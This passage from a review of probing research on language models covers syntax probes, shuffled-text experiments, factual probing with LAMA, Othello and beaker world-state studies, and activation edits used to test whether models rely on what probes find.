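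Researchers also tested subject-verb agreement directly from the models' predictions. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg developed this test in 2016, using Wikipedia sentences in which another noun comes between subject and verb, and found that LSTMs trained only to predict words made many errors on the hard cases. Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues obtained reliable agreement from LSTM language models, even in nonsense sentences made by replacing words with random others of the same grammatical form. This removes most of the help that meaning provides, and because the replacements are real words, it avoids the strange spelling of the Jabberwocky sentences.

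Sinha and colleagues hid the verb and checked whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one. They balanced the Wikipedia sentences between singular and plural, so that always answering "singular" would score 50%. The table shows these results beside the probes' scores. The probes for a word's parent used the Penn Treebank, and the other two probes come from Conneau and colleagues' ten tasks.

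| Text the model trained on | Word's parent, MLP probe | Word's parent, linear probe | Number of the subject, probe | Neighbours in reverse order, probe | Agreement, no probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 87.0 | 66.5 | 85.1 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled runs of four words | 85.6 | 66.5 | 85.7 | 76.1 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled runs of two words | 84.7 | 64.7 | 84.9 | 75.4 | 61.3 |
| Shuffled single words | 79.4 | 57.2 | 83.5 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
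| Random words | 80.1 | 57.3 | 71.3 | 57.4 | 65.4 |

Shuffling runs of four words barely changed the parsing scores, but the model's accuracy at choosing a verb to match the subject fell by 24 points. The probe for the subject's number even did slightly better on this model than on the normal one. The random-words model could not learn from its training which words belong together, yet an MLP probe found the correct parent for 80 percent of words. A probe can therefore reach most of normal RoBERTa's 87 percent by learning to parse from some 40,000 annotated sentences, as long as the vectors preserve the words and their positions.

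Sinha and colleagues concluded that tests without a trained probe expose syntactic failures that probes miss. Their agreement data support this only for sentences that made sense. These were the Wikipedia sentences and a set of constructed sentence pairs, where the normal RoBERTa model scored 88 and the models trained on shuffled text scored between 71 and 74. On Gulordava's nonsense sentences, the normal model scored 68.7, the model trained on shuffled single words 68.1, and the one trained on shuffled runs of four words 69.5, with standard deviations as high as 14 points.

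The same experiment was also relevant to Manning and colleagues' argument that learned syntax helped explain these models' success. After further training on standard language-understanding tasks, the model first trained on text with its individual words shuffled was on average only 3.3 points less accurate than normal RoBERTa. Sinha and colleagues took this to mean that statistics about which words occur together explain most of the models' success.

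### How word order leaked in

The models trained on shuffled text had learned more about word order than that text was supposed to contain. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues showed this in a reply, *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022). They gave a linear probe the vectors of two words from a normal sentence and asked which came first. The probe was right 72 percent of the time for RoBERTa trained on text whose words were shuffled individually, and 80 percent for normal RoBERTa. It did no better than chance for a RoBERTa without position embeddings, the vectors that mark each word's place in the sentence and are the only source of information about order in this kind of transformer.

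The shuffled text leaked information about word order mainly through tokenization. Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence before RoBERTa's tokenizer split many of them into pieces. The pieces of each word therefore stayed together and in order, and the model could learn from them that neighbouring positions are related. Shuffled short sentences also keep some of their original adjacent word pairs by chance.

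A subtler leak came from sentence length, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones. Ravishankar and colleagues checked this by training small models on randomly drawn words, so the text had no grammar. The position embeddings showed a pattern when word frequencies differed between short and long sentences, but not when they were the same for all sentences.

The researchers then broke down the parsing scores by the distance between a word and its parent. The model trained on shuffled single words came closest to normal RoBERTa when the two words were adjacent and fell further behind on longer links. Adjacent links are common, so an overall score understates the loss on longer ones.

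Shuffling also lowered scores on harder tasks. The drop was less than 2 points on two question-answering and reasoning tasks, but averaged 8.1 points on a group of more context-sensitive ones. One of these uses sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where the model can't work out who "he" is without knowing who explained the theory to whom. Normal RoBERTa scored 73.5 on this task and the shuffled model 62.9.

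This weakens the claim that word order hardly matters in training. It does less to restore confidence in the probes. The random-words model had the same leak, because it also received the pieces of each word in order, but the order of those pieces can't have taught it how verbs relate to their subjects. So the probe's 80 percent on this model must still come mostly from what the probe itself learned.

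### The pipeline claim re-tested

Tenney and colleagues had reported that BERT's layers handle parts of speech first, then parsing, then meaning. In 2019, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah similarly found, using Conneau's ten tasks, that BERT's lower layers capture surface features such as sentence length, the middle layers syntax and the top layers semantics. Researchers widely accepted this account. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) pointed out that both papers had judged their results by eye, and ran statistical tests on the published numbers.

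Across the ten tasks, the rank correlation between a task's best layer and its supposed place in the pipeline was 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. It fell to 0.27 without the two surface tasks. The best layer was between 6 and 9 for all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones. Some differences between layers were also tiny, such as the 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11 on tense.

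However, part of this overlap may come from how the tasks are labeled. The "semantic" tasks include tense and subject number, which are arguably grammatical, and Niu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer who objected to the label. If those tasks are really syntactic, their position in the middle layers fits the pipeline well enough.

Their criticism of Tenney and colleagues is more instructive because the order passed one statistical test in that case. The expected layer, based on each layer's gain in score, had a correlation of 0.93 with the pipeline order. The centre of gravity, based on the learned layer weights, had a correlation of only 0.32, which could easily be due to chance.

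Niu and colleagues argued that the expected layer conflates how deep a task's gains occur with how evenly they are spread. If each of BERT's 24 layers improved the score equally, the expected layer would be 12.5. A task whose gains are concentrated in the early layers gets a much lower value. A task can therefore appear to belong to a higher layer only because its gains are more evenly spread. This seems to be what happened with the semantic tasks, because the largest gain came in the first four layers for every task, and in the very first for six of the eight. They concluded that the evidence for a pipeline was "at best, inconclusive", and equally compatible with all kinds of information running in parallel through the layers.

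They also built a new probe, GridLoc, which learns which layers and words to rely on for each sentence. They trained it on the ten tasks with 20 random starting points and recorded the results at 30 stages of training. The best layer again matched the pipeline moderately when the surface tasks were included (0.50) and hardly at all when they were excluded (0.13). It also varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of more than one layer on six of the ten tasks.

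GridLoc's choice of words was much steadier. For tense, it concentrated on the verb or the piece of the verb that carried the ending, and for subject number, on the subject noun. The exception was tree depth, for which the probe picked prepositions from low layers and nouns from higher ones, so a single kind of information, part of speech, came from different layers. BERT's vectors were organised linguistically, but layer number was a poor guide to that organisation.

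Other tests of the pipeline order gave mixed results. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same sequence in a Dutch model and in multilingual BERT, but its closer analysis of part-of-speech tagging suggested the sequence was less neat than it seemed. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), erasing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's word predictions most in the upper layers, though the pipeline order gives no particular reason to expect that information to matter there.

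The idea still appears in work on large language models. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) calls it an "emergent consensus" that syntactic analysis comes before semantic processing, and partially confirms this with geometric methods. *Derivational Probing* (2025) gives some support to a more limited sequence within syntax. It concluded that BERT builds syntax trees from the bottom up, with small phrases before larger structures. Neither result requires separate layers for each step, which was the part of the claim that Niu and colleagues attacked.

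### The polar probe and its limits

The structural probe can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because the distances between the words are the same. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues designed a *polar probe* that recovers the labels and directions of syntactic relations as well as distances (*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, 2024). Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had found this kind of test missing.

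$B(h_i - h_j)$ can be pictured as an arrow from one word to another. As in the structural probe, its length indicates how far apart the words are in the tree. The researchers also trained arrows for the same relation, such as subject and verb, to point the same way, and arrows for different relations to be perpendicular. To label a new link, the probe finds the relation whose average arrow lies along the same line as the link's arrow. If the two arrows point in opposite directions, the words have swapped roles.

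The polar probe recovered as many edges as the structural probe. It got the words, direction and label all correct for 70.2 percent of edges with BERT-large, 62.9 percent with Llama-2-7B and 60.6 percent with Mistral-7B. BERT-large is far smaller than the other two models, but it can use the words on both sides of each word, whereas they can use only the preceding words.

To measure labelling alone, the researchers tested whether arrows for the same relation were more alike than arrows for different ones. The AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking, was 0.95. On a model with random weights the same probe scored 0.50, so the probe couldn't learn the relations by itself. The trained model's raw vectors scored 0.80 without a probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues attributed this to words of the same part of speech having similar vectors. A subject relation usually joins a noun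 to a verb, so much of the labelling may depend on parts of speech more than on the relation itself.

A year later, the same group tested when such probes fail. For *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences that varied the distance between subject and verb, the depth of nesting and the number of other nouns. Adverbs between the subject and the verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", were enough to disrupt the probes. At a distance of three words, accuracy on the subject-verb link had dropped by about 40 percentage points.

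In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", producing a wrong tree. Hewitt's four example sentences had suggested that the structural probe kept subject and verb together in such cases. The larger test found the opposite for the left-to-right models, though BERT-large did somewhat better. The probability the model assigned to a word hardly affected the result. Diego-Simón and colleagues inferred that the probes should cope better with nonsense than with long or deeply nested links. The Jabberwocky results are a reason for some caution about this inference, since an improbable real word is a milder test than an invented one.

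Overall, the probes still beat the raw vectors and a distance-based baseline by a wide margin. The researchers couldn't tell whether the remaining errors came from the models or from the probes, which were trained on sentences where most links were between adjacent words.

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored the structural probe separately for each of 42 grammatical relations. The probe did best on fixed expressions and worst on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". How common a relation was didn't explain the ranking.

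Three quantities accounted for 74 percent of the variation between relations in BERT-base: the average distance between the two words, the spread of those distances, and how much the parent words varied in meaning. The pattern held in four other models, up to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, but not in RoBERTa trained on shuffled text. A rule of grammar applies to verbs regardless of their meaning, so Vigneaux and colleagues took the effect of varied parent words as a measure of how far the models fall short of abstract syntax. The effect could also come from a limit of the probe, which has to fit all the words with a single matrix.

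### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If probes measured the syntactic knowledge that a model relies on, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The team, which included Christopher Manning, who had introduced the structural probe with Hewitt, trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each model and compared the scores with that model's accuracy on BLiMP. BLiMP contains 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

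None of the three probes predicted overall accuracy. The structural probe's score explained about 5 percent of the variation between models, which was not statistically significant, and the probes did no better on subject-verb agreement. The only significant relationship was with accuracy on words such as "himself" that must match an earlier noun. But a control probe, trained only to recover how similar two words are in a static set of word vectors, also predicted results on one of BLiMP's tests of word forms, so Agarwal and colleagues suspected that the relationship was a coincidence.

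They also looked at individual sentences from the hardest tests. When the right verb form depends on the link between subject and verb, one would expect the model to choose correctly more often if the probe finds that link. The probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40 to 60 percent of the time.

With 32 models, many of them similarly accurate, a modest correlation could have gone undetected. The lack of a correlation across models also doesn't prove that any one model fails to use the structure a probe finds. But it does rule out using UUAS to judge which of two models has the better grammar.

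The evidence therefore supports the claim that language models represent syntax, but not that they represent "entire syntax trees". Normal training gives a model's vectors information about grammatical links that word identity and position don't supply, and BERT's 20-point lead on nonsense words is good evidence that some of this information doesn't depend on meaning. Probes recover it approximately, and much better for short links than for long ones. The agreement tests are independent evidence that models follow grammatical rules in their output, at least in ordinary sentences. As Vigneaux and colleagues acknowledge, it is still unproven that models follow these rules by using the structure the probes detect.

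## 2019–2023: Probing for meaning and facts

From 2019, researchers also tested language models for two kinds of meaning: factual knowledge, such as where Dante was born, and the state of a situation described in a text, such as whether a chest still holds a key after someone takes the key out. Edge probing had suggested that context helped less with semantic labels than with syntactic ones, but it hadn't tested either kind of meaning.

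Within two years, the claims about facts had lost much of their support. The claims about situations have held up better.

### Asking BERT to fill in the blank

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, gave BERT prompts such as "Dante was born in ____" and had it predict the missing word, as it had done in training. The test uses the model's own prediction rather than a trained classifier, so no probe can learn the answers from labels.

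The largest part of LAMA, their test set, has 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each fact consists of a subject (Dante), a relation (place of birth) and an object (Florence). The researchers wrote one sentence template for each of 41 relations, and the models ranked about 21,000 single words as possible answers. The table shows how often each model ranked the right word first. For comparison, it also shows the scores from always giving the most common answer for the relation and from a conventional system that extracts facts from text. That system received sentences known to state the facts and help with matching names.

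| Type of relation | Most common answer | Fact-extraction system | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, such as capital cities | 1.8 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| Many-to-one, such as place of birth | 23.9 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| Many-to-many, such as shared borders | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.3 |
| All 41 relations | 22.0 | 33.8 | 32.3 |

Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models trained on ever more text "might become a viable alternative to traditional knowledge bases". But BERT beat always guessing the most common answer by only 10 points overall, and two of the 41 relations were one-to-one. The researchers also warned that BERT might be answering correctly only because it had learned which names tend to occur together.

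Researchers described the scores as a lower bound on what the models know, because better templates might bring out more facts. But the scores are a lower bound only if the right answers come from knowledge.

### Names and templates that give the answer away

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) found that BERT often guessed facts from names. It correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

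To measure the effect, they removed questions with helpful names in two steps. They first deleted those whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ____". This removed 12 percent of all questions and 81 percent of those about manufacturers. For questions about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death, they then prompted BERT for the language, country or city where each part of the name was common. If the right answer was among its top three predictions, they deleted the question. BERT-base's score fell from 29.2 percent to 20.2, and BERT-large's from 30.6 to 23.0.

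Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT in which they replaced the subject's name with a vector learned from Wikipedia's text and links. Its score barely changed, from 29.1 to 28.2, so most of BERT's drop probably came from the loss of helpful names, not from the remaining questions being about more obscure facts.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, examined the templates instead. They built a second test set with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation was equally common. The five most common answers to a relation covered 48 percent of its questions on average in LAMA and 8 percent in the new set. BERT-large's answers were almost as concentrated in the new set as in LAMA, with its five most frequent answers given to 52 percent of the questions, compared with 58 percent in LAMA. Its accuracy fell from 30.4 percent in LAMA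 to 16.5 percent in the new set.

They then hid the subject as well, leaving sentences such as "____ was born in ____". For more than half of the relations, BERT's answers without the subject correlated above 0.6 with its answers when the subject was included. The template alone therefore strongly influenced the answer.

This also explained why some templates worked better than others. For the relation "work location", the template "used to work in" scored 11.0 percent on LAMA, while "was born in" scored 40.3 percent, even though it is about birthplace. The second template happened to produce a mix of answers much closer to LAMA's.

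Cao and colleagues reasonably concluded that BERT and similar models were not reliable sources of facts, but their results don't show that BERT had learned no facts. In the new test set, always giving the most common answer would score only 1.7 percent. BERT beat that baseline by about 15 points, a larger lead than in LAMA. Some of this lead may come from names that hint at the answer, which the researchers don't appear to have filtered out. The drop in accuracy may also partly reflect rarer answers, since Petroni and colleagues had found that BERT did better on objects that its training text mentioned more often.

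### Optimised prompts and a random BERT

Other researchers had taken up the idea of a lower bound and used training examples to search for better prompts. That brought back the problem with trained probes, because information about the task can also get into a prompt from the training examples.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the words of each template with vectors and tuned those vectors on 800 facts per relation while keeping BERT frozen. None of these facts appeared in LAMA. BERT-base's accuracy rose from 31.1 percent with handwritten templates to 48.6 percent with the tuned vectors.

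They then tuned prompts for a BERT with random weights, which can't have stored any facts. On a slightly smaller version of LAMA, the tuned prompts scored 50.8 percent with the trained model and 19.9 percent with the random one. Nearly all of the random model's correct answers were the most common answer for the relation in question. In LAMA, for example, Antarctica is the answer to 72 percent of the questions about continents. A word-counting classifier without a language model scored 24.6 percent overall and 62.0 percent on manufacturers, by learning, for example, to link "Chevrolet" in a car's name to its maker.

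Zhong and colleagues compared these baselines to the control tasks used for linguistic probes. But we can't simply subtract the random model's score from the trained model's, because a prompt may exploit its training examples more easily with a trained model. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for real words instead of vectors, scored 0 with the random BERT, but with the trained one, its prompts for six relations produced the most common answer more than 95 percent of the time. Its prompt for the position a person held included the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", and BERT predicted "bishop" for everyone in the test.

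Zhong and colleagues therefore labelled a LAMA question "easy" if the word-counting classifier or a partly or fully randomised BERT could answer it after training on the example facts, and "hard" if none of them could.

| Prompt for BERT-base | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Tuned vectors | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

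AutoPrompt's 11-point improvement over the handwritten templates shrank to 2.4 points on hard facts. The tuned vectors still beat the templates by almost 9 points on these facts, so they probably retrieved some that the templates had missed. Zhong and colleagues cautioned that a better classifier might predict some of the hard facts from the examples too.

*Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (2021) found that fixed word vectors could answer such queries as well as BERT. It suggested that BERT might largely be taking words of the right type, such as cities, and picking the one most closely associated with the subject.

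### Beakers, chests and keys

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether two transformers, BART and T5, represent the unstated consequences of what a text describes. For example, if a text says that a chest contains only a key and that you pick up the key, it follows that the chest is now empty.

One set of texts described beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The other came from a text-based game with rooms and objects. The researchers first trained the models further on these texts, then froze them and trained linear probes on their representations. For the beakers, the probe was given only the vectors for the words that stated a beaker's original contents, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and had to predict its contents after all the instructions. This is possible because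 these models' encoders process the whole text before the probe is applied, so the vectors for early words can reflect later instructions.

The table gives the percentage of individual items the probe got entirely right and the percentage of texts for which it got the whole situation right.

| Method | Beakers, each | Beakers, whole situation | Game, each item | Game, whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
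| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on a random transformer | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Most of the score on individual beakers didn't require a trained model, because many beakers never change. T5 scored about 11 points higher than a random transformer and 13 points higher than a baseline that assumed no change. The game results were stronger. Models trained only on the game texts did much worse than those first trained on ordinary text, so the ability came mostly from general language training.

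The researchers then tested whether the models used this information. They took two texts that began with the same description of the beakers. The first text ended with beaker 1 being drained, and the second with beaker 2 being drained. They ran both through the model, then replaced the first text's vectors for the description of beaker 2 with those from the second text. The combined vectors didn't come from any real text, but they should represent a situation in which both beakers are empty.

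After the swap, 75.4 percent of the instructions T5 generated made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two original texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7 percent, compared with 20.4 and 16.1. The swap didn't involve the probe, so the effect can't have come from anything the probe learned from its labels. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that the models use the information in the form the probe found. Li, Nye and Andreas also left open whether the models' mistakes in generating text came from errors in their representation of the situation.

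### An Othello board in the wrong colours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for a model's representation of a situation that its training text never describes. They trained a small GPT-style transformer from scratch to predict the next move in 20 million random but legal games of the board game Othello. Its input was only lists of moves, such as "C5", with no rules and no picture of the board.

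In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing the colour of the discs already on the board. The trained model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves. When the researchers chose one and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the model can't have simply memorised games.

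Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4 percent, not much better than the 26.7 percent they achieved on a random network. MLP probes got the error down to 1.7 percent on the trained model but no lower than 25.4 percent on the random one. The researchers concluded that the model's representation of the board is "nonlinear in an essential way".

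Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, overturned that conclusion by changing the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" or "white". A linear probe on the same model reached 99.6 percent accuracy with the new labels, compared with 75.0 percent with the old ones.

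A little algebra shows how this can happen. For a square with a disc on it, let $m$ be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let $t$ be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. If $c$ is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe can add $m$ and $t$ but can't multiply them. Knowing only that a disc is "mine" doesn't reveal its colour, because the player about to move is Black half the time. An MLP can multiply $m$ and $t$, which is why it succeeded with the colour labels.

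The same reasoning roughly predicts a linear probe's accuracy on colours. About 53 percent of the squares in the data were empty, so a probe that identified all of those and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 percent of the time, close to the 75 to 80 percent that linear probes scored.

"Mine" and "yours" are also more useful categories for predicting moves, because the rules are then the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues warned of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. A negative result can mean that the information is missing or that the researcher chose the wrong category. The low linear scores were accurate, but it was a mistake to treat them as a fact about the model rather than about the labels.

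Both groups edited the model's internal representation of the board to test whether its predicted moves would change to match. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their MLP probe classified one square as holding a different disc. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. On average, the predictions contained 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

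Nanda and colleagues could make the same kind of change by adding a vector at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $v$ is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way reduced the errors from an average of 2.72 without the edit to 0.10, and removing a disc left 0.02. Because the edit used the probe's own directions, it showed that the model uses the information in the form the probe found.

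The model's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. In the second half of the game, the model often found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe could first read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggested that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are left. Editing the board representation still worked late in the game, leaving an average of 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the model probably uses both the board and simpler rules.

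### Giving the same words different meanings

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, developed a stricter way to separate what a language model has learned from what its probe has learned. They trained a transformer on a million short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each training text gave the program's actions, such as "move" and "turn right", and showed the grid at the start and end but not in between. Partway through a program, the probe had to predict the robot's position and direction, and whether it was facing a rock.

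Even if the model only recorded the actions, a probe could learn to do this by itself. Jin and Rinard therefore also trained probes with labels from an altered version of the language, in which "turn right" meant turn left, "turn left" meant move, and "move" meant turn right. Working out the robot's position from the actions is equally hard under either set of meanings. If the probe does better with the real meanings, the model's states must contain more than a record of the actions.

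Let $\text{acc}(A, B)$ be the probe's accuracy when the language model has trained on meanings $A$ and the probe on meanings $B$. With $M$ for the real meanings and $M'$ for the imaginary ones, the test is whether

$$\text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M, M') > 0$$

The comparison is fair if the imaginary meanings are at least as easy for the probe as the real ones, both when the model has trained on the same meanings as the probe and when it hasn't:

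$$\text{acc}(M', M') \ge \text{acc}(M, M) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{acc}(M, M') \ge \text{acc}(M', M)$$

Jin and Rinard argued by symmetry that both conditions hold here, because swapping the meanings of the actions leaves the language just as hard to learn. A random-label control task, by contrast, can differ from the real task in difficulty as well as meaning.

The difference was positive for both linear and MLP probes, but a higher raw score didn't mean a larger difference. Training programs had 6 to 10 actions, and the training data showed the grid only after that many. For those grids, an MLP with two hidden layers scored about 51 percent, and 15 points of that depended on the real meanings. For grids after fewer or more actions, it scored about 58 percent, but only 7 points depended on the real meanings. Someone comparing only raw accuracy would have concluded that the model represented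 the unfamiliar grids better.

The result also depends on the choice of imaginary meanings. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the difference was around zero. They attributed this to the labels being too similar, since the robot mostly follows a mirror image of its real path. The method can therefore confirm that a model has learned something, but a null result doesn't show that it hasn't.

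It is also hard to apply to ordinary language. Applying it to parts of speech would require knowing what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb. A positive result also shows only that the model learned the information, not that the model uses it.

### Why the findings about situations held up better

Petroni and colleagues' measurements were sound, and Zhong and colleagues obtained the same 31.1 percent for BERT-base with the handwritten templates. The weak point was inferring from a correct answer that BERT had stored the fact. BERT did store some facts, but LAMA couldn't measure how many, and BERT's answers depended too much on names and templates for it to replace a database.

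The Othello edits are harder to dismiss. A probe that had learned the board from its labels alone could still score well, but there would be no reason for edits along its directions to change the model's moves correctly. An edit that only disrupted the model would probably produce illegal moves rather than the moves that are legal on the new board. The beaker swap is weaker evidence because it moved everything in the description's vectors at once, and the model's output still often failed to reflect the swap.

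The Othello and beaker studies had other advantages over LAMA besides interventions. They used small, closed worlds in which researchers knew the exact state at every step, and their models were trained specifically on those worlds. LAMA's facts come from the real world, where a name often hints at the answer. LAMA measured BERT's own output, so it already tested whether BERT used the information it had, but it lacked a comparison that separated knowing from guessing. When Poerner and Cao supplied one, much of the apparent knowledge disappeared.

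In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello work to seven models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They looked for a linear mapping to match one model's representations to another's, rather than training probes on board labels, and reported up to 99 percent accuracy. They called this considerably stronger evidence than earlier studies had given. The result suggests that different models learn similar structures, but it is less direct evidence that they represent a board than the earlier edits were, because models trained on the same games could also share other structures.

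Yuan and Søgaard also found that the models made more errors when producing two moves in a row than when producing one. After training on all the available championship games, the models' error rates were 3 to 14 percent for one move and 22 to 37 percent for two. After training on the much larger set of random games, the rates were below 0.1 percent for one move and 3 to 6 percent for two.

Later studies of described situations have mostly tested models' answers rather than their internal representations. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) used a task in which models read what seven boxes contain and then track up to 12 changes. It reported results separately for boxes that never change, because a model can get those right by copying the original description. Copying also accounts for much of the accuracy on individual beakers.

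*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested models on more natural stories and found that they did far better than earlier work had reported. It suggested that the box task had made models look worse by requiring them to follow an artificial procedure. This makes it more plausible that ordinary language models keep track of situations, but doesn't show how they do it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) pointed out that researchers had studied how models link objects to fixed properties, but had not yet studied how models other than toy ones update those properties when something changes.

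## 2018–2025: Does the model use what a probe finds?

The Othello researchers edited a model's activations to see whether its moves would change. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues had already tried this kind of edit on grammar in *Under the Hood* (2018). They probed an LSTM language model, word by word, for the number (singular or plural) of a sentence's main verb. When the LSTM went on to prefer the correct verb form, the probe on the second layer's hidden state was right 90 percent of the time on average. When it went on to prefer the wrong form, the probe was right only 62 percent of the time, and the number information was often faulty from the subject onwards, before any misleading noun had appeared.

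They therefore made their edit at the subject. They paused the LSTM there, measured the probe's error $E$ against the correct number, and shifted the state $h$ slightly in the direction that reduced the error:

$$h' = h - \eta \frac{\partial E}{\partial h}$$

The constant $\eta$, which they set to 0.5, controls the size of the shift. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", it had originally given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the edit, "suggests" was clearly more probable, while the probabilities of the words between the edit and the verb hardly changed.

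Accuracy rose from 78.1 percent to 85.4 on ordinary sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 on Gulordava's nonsense sentences. The first gain amounts to only three of the 41 ordinary sentences. The second amounts to 18 of the 369 nonsense sentences, which is better evidence. The edit used the correct answer, so the LSTM had not become better at grammar, but its choice of verb evidently depends on at least some of the activations from which the probe decodes grammatical number.

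### Probing for information that a task doesn't need

Subject-verb agreement depends on grammatical number, so it is a favourable case for finding that a model uses what a probe detects. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, by contrast, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) made a property useless for a model's task and checked whether a probe would still find it.

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected the 69,652 training pairs, out of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it couldn't help a model tell one answer from another. They called this kind of selection a *control dataset* and built two more, one in which every subject was singular and one in which every object was. For comparison,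 they trained the same models on equally large random samples of ordinary pairs. They then probed all the models with three of Conneau's tests, on which guessing scores 50 percent.

| Sentence vector | Tense: varied in training | Tense: constant | Subject number: varied | Subject number: constant | Object number: varied | Object number: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
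| LSTM, average state | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, max-pooling | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

The probes scored almost the same whether or not the property could have helped in training. Much of the information came from the GloVe word vectors that the models started with. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent for the LSTM with averaged states. That was still above chance, and it hardly depended on whether tense had varied.

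The selection was imperfect because it relied on an automatic parser, and its tense labels agreed with Conneau's only 89 percent of the time. To avoid such problems, the researchers also invented a task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" later in a random half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. The probe did worse when the network's states were smaller, although the network solved the task equally well. A network with spare capacity may therefore keep information it does not need.

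### Erasing a property from BERT

Ravichander and colleagues changed what a model had to learn. Researchers can instead test whether an existing model uses a property by erasing it from the model's representations and measuring how the predictions change. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with the 12-layer BERT, using a method called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP).

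INLP starts by training a linear probe for the property. If the probe's weights are $w$, the method multiplies every representation by

$$P = I - \frac{ww^\top}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

This removes the part of the vector that lies along $w$, so the probe can no longer detect the property. Another probe may still find it in a different direction, so INLP trains a new probe on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always giving the most common label. With many labels, each round removes one direction per label. Erasing the 41 dependency labels took 18 rounds, which removed 738 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers.

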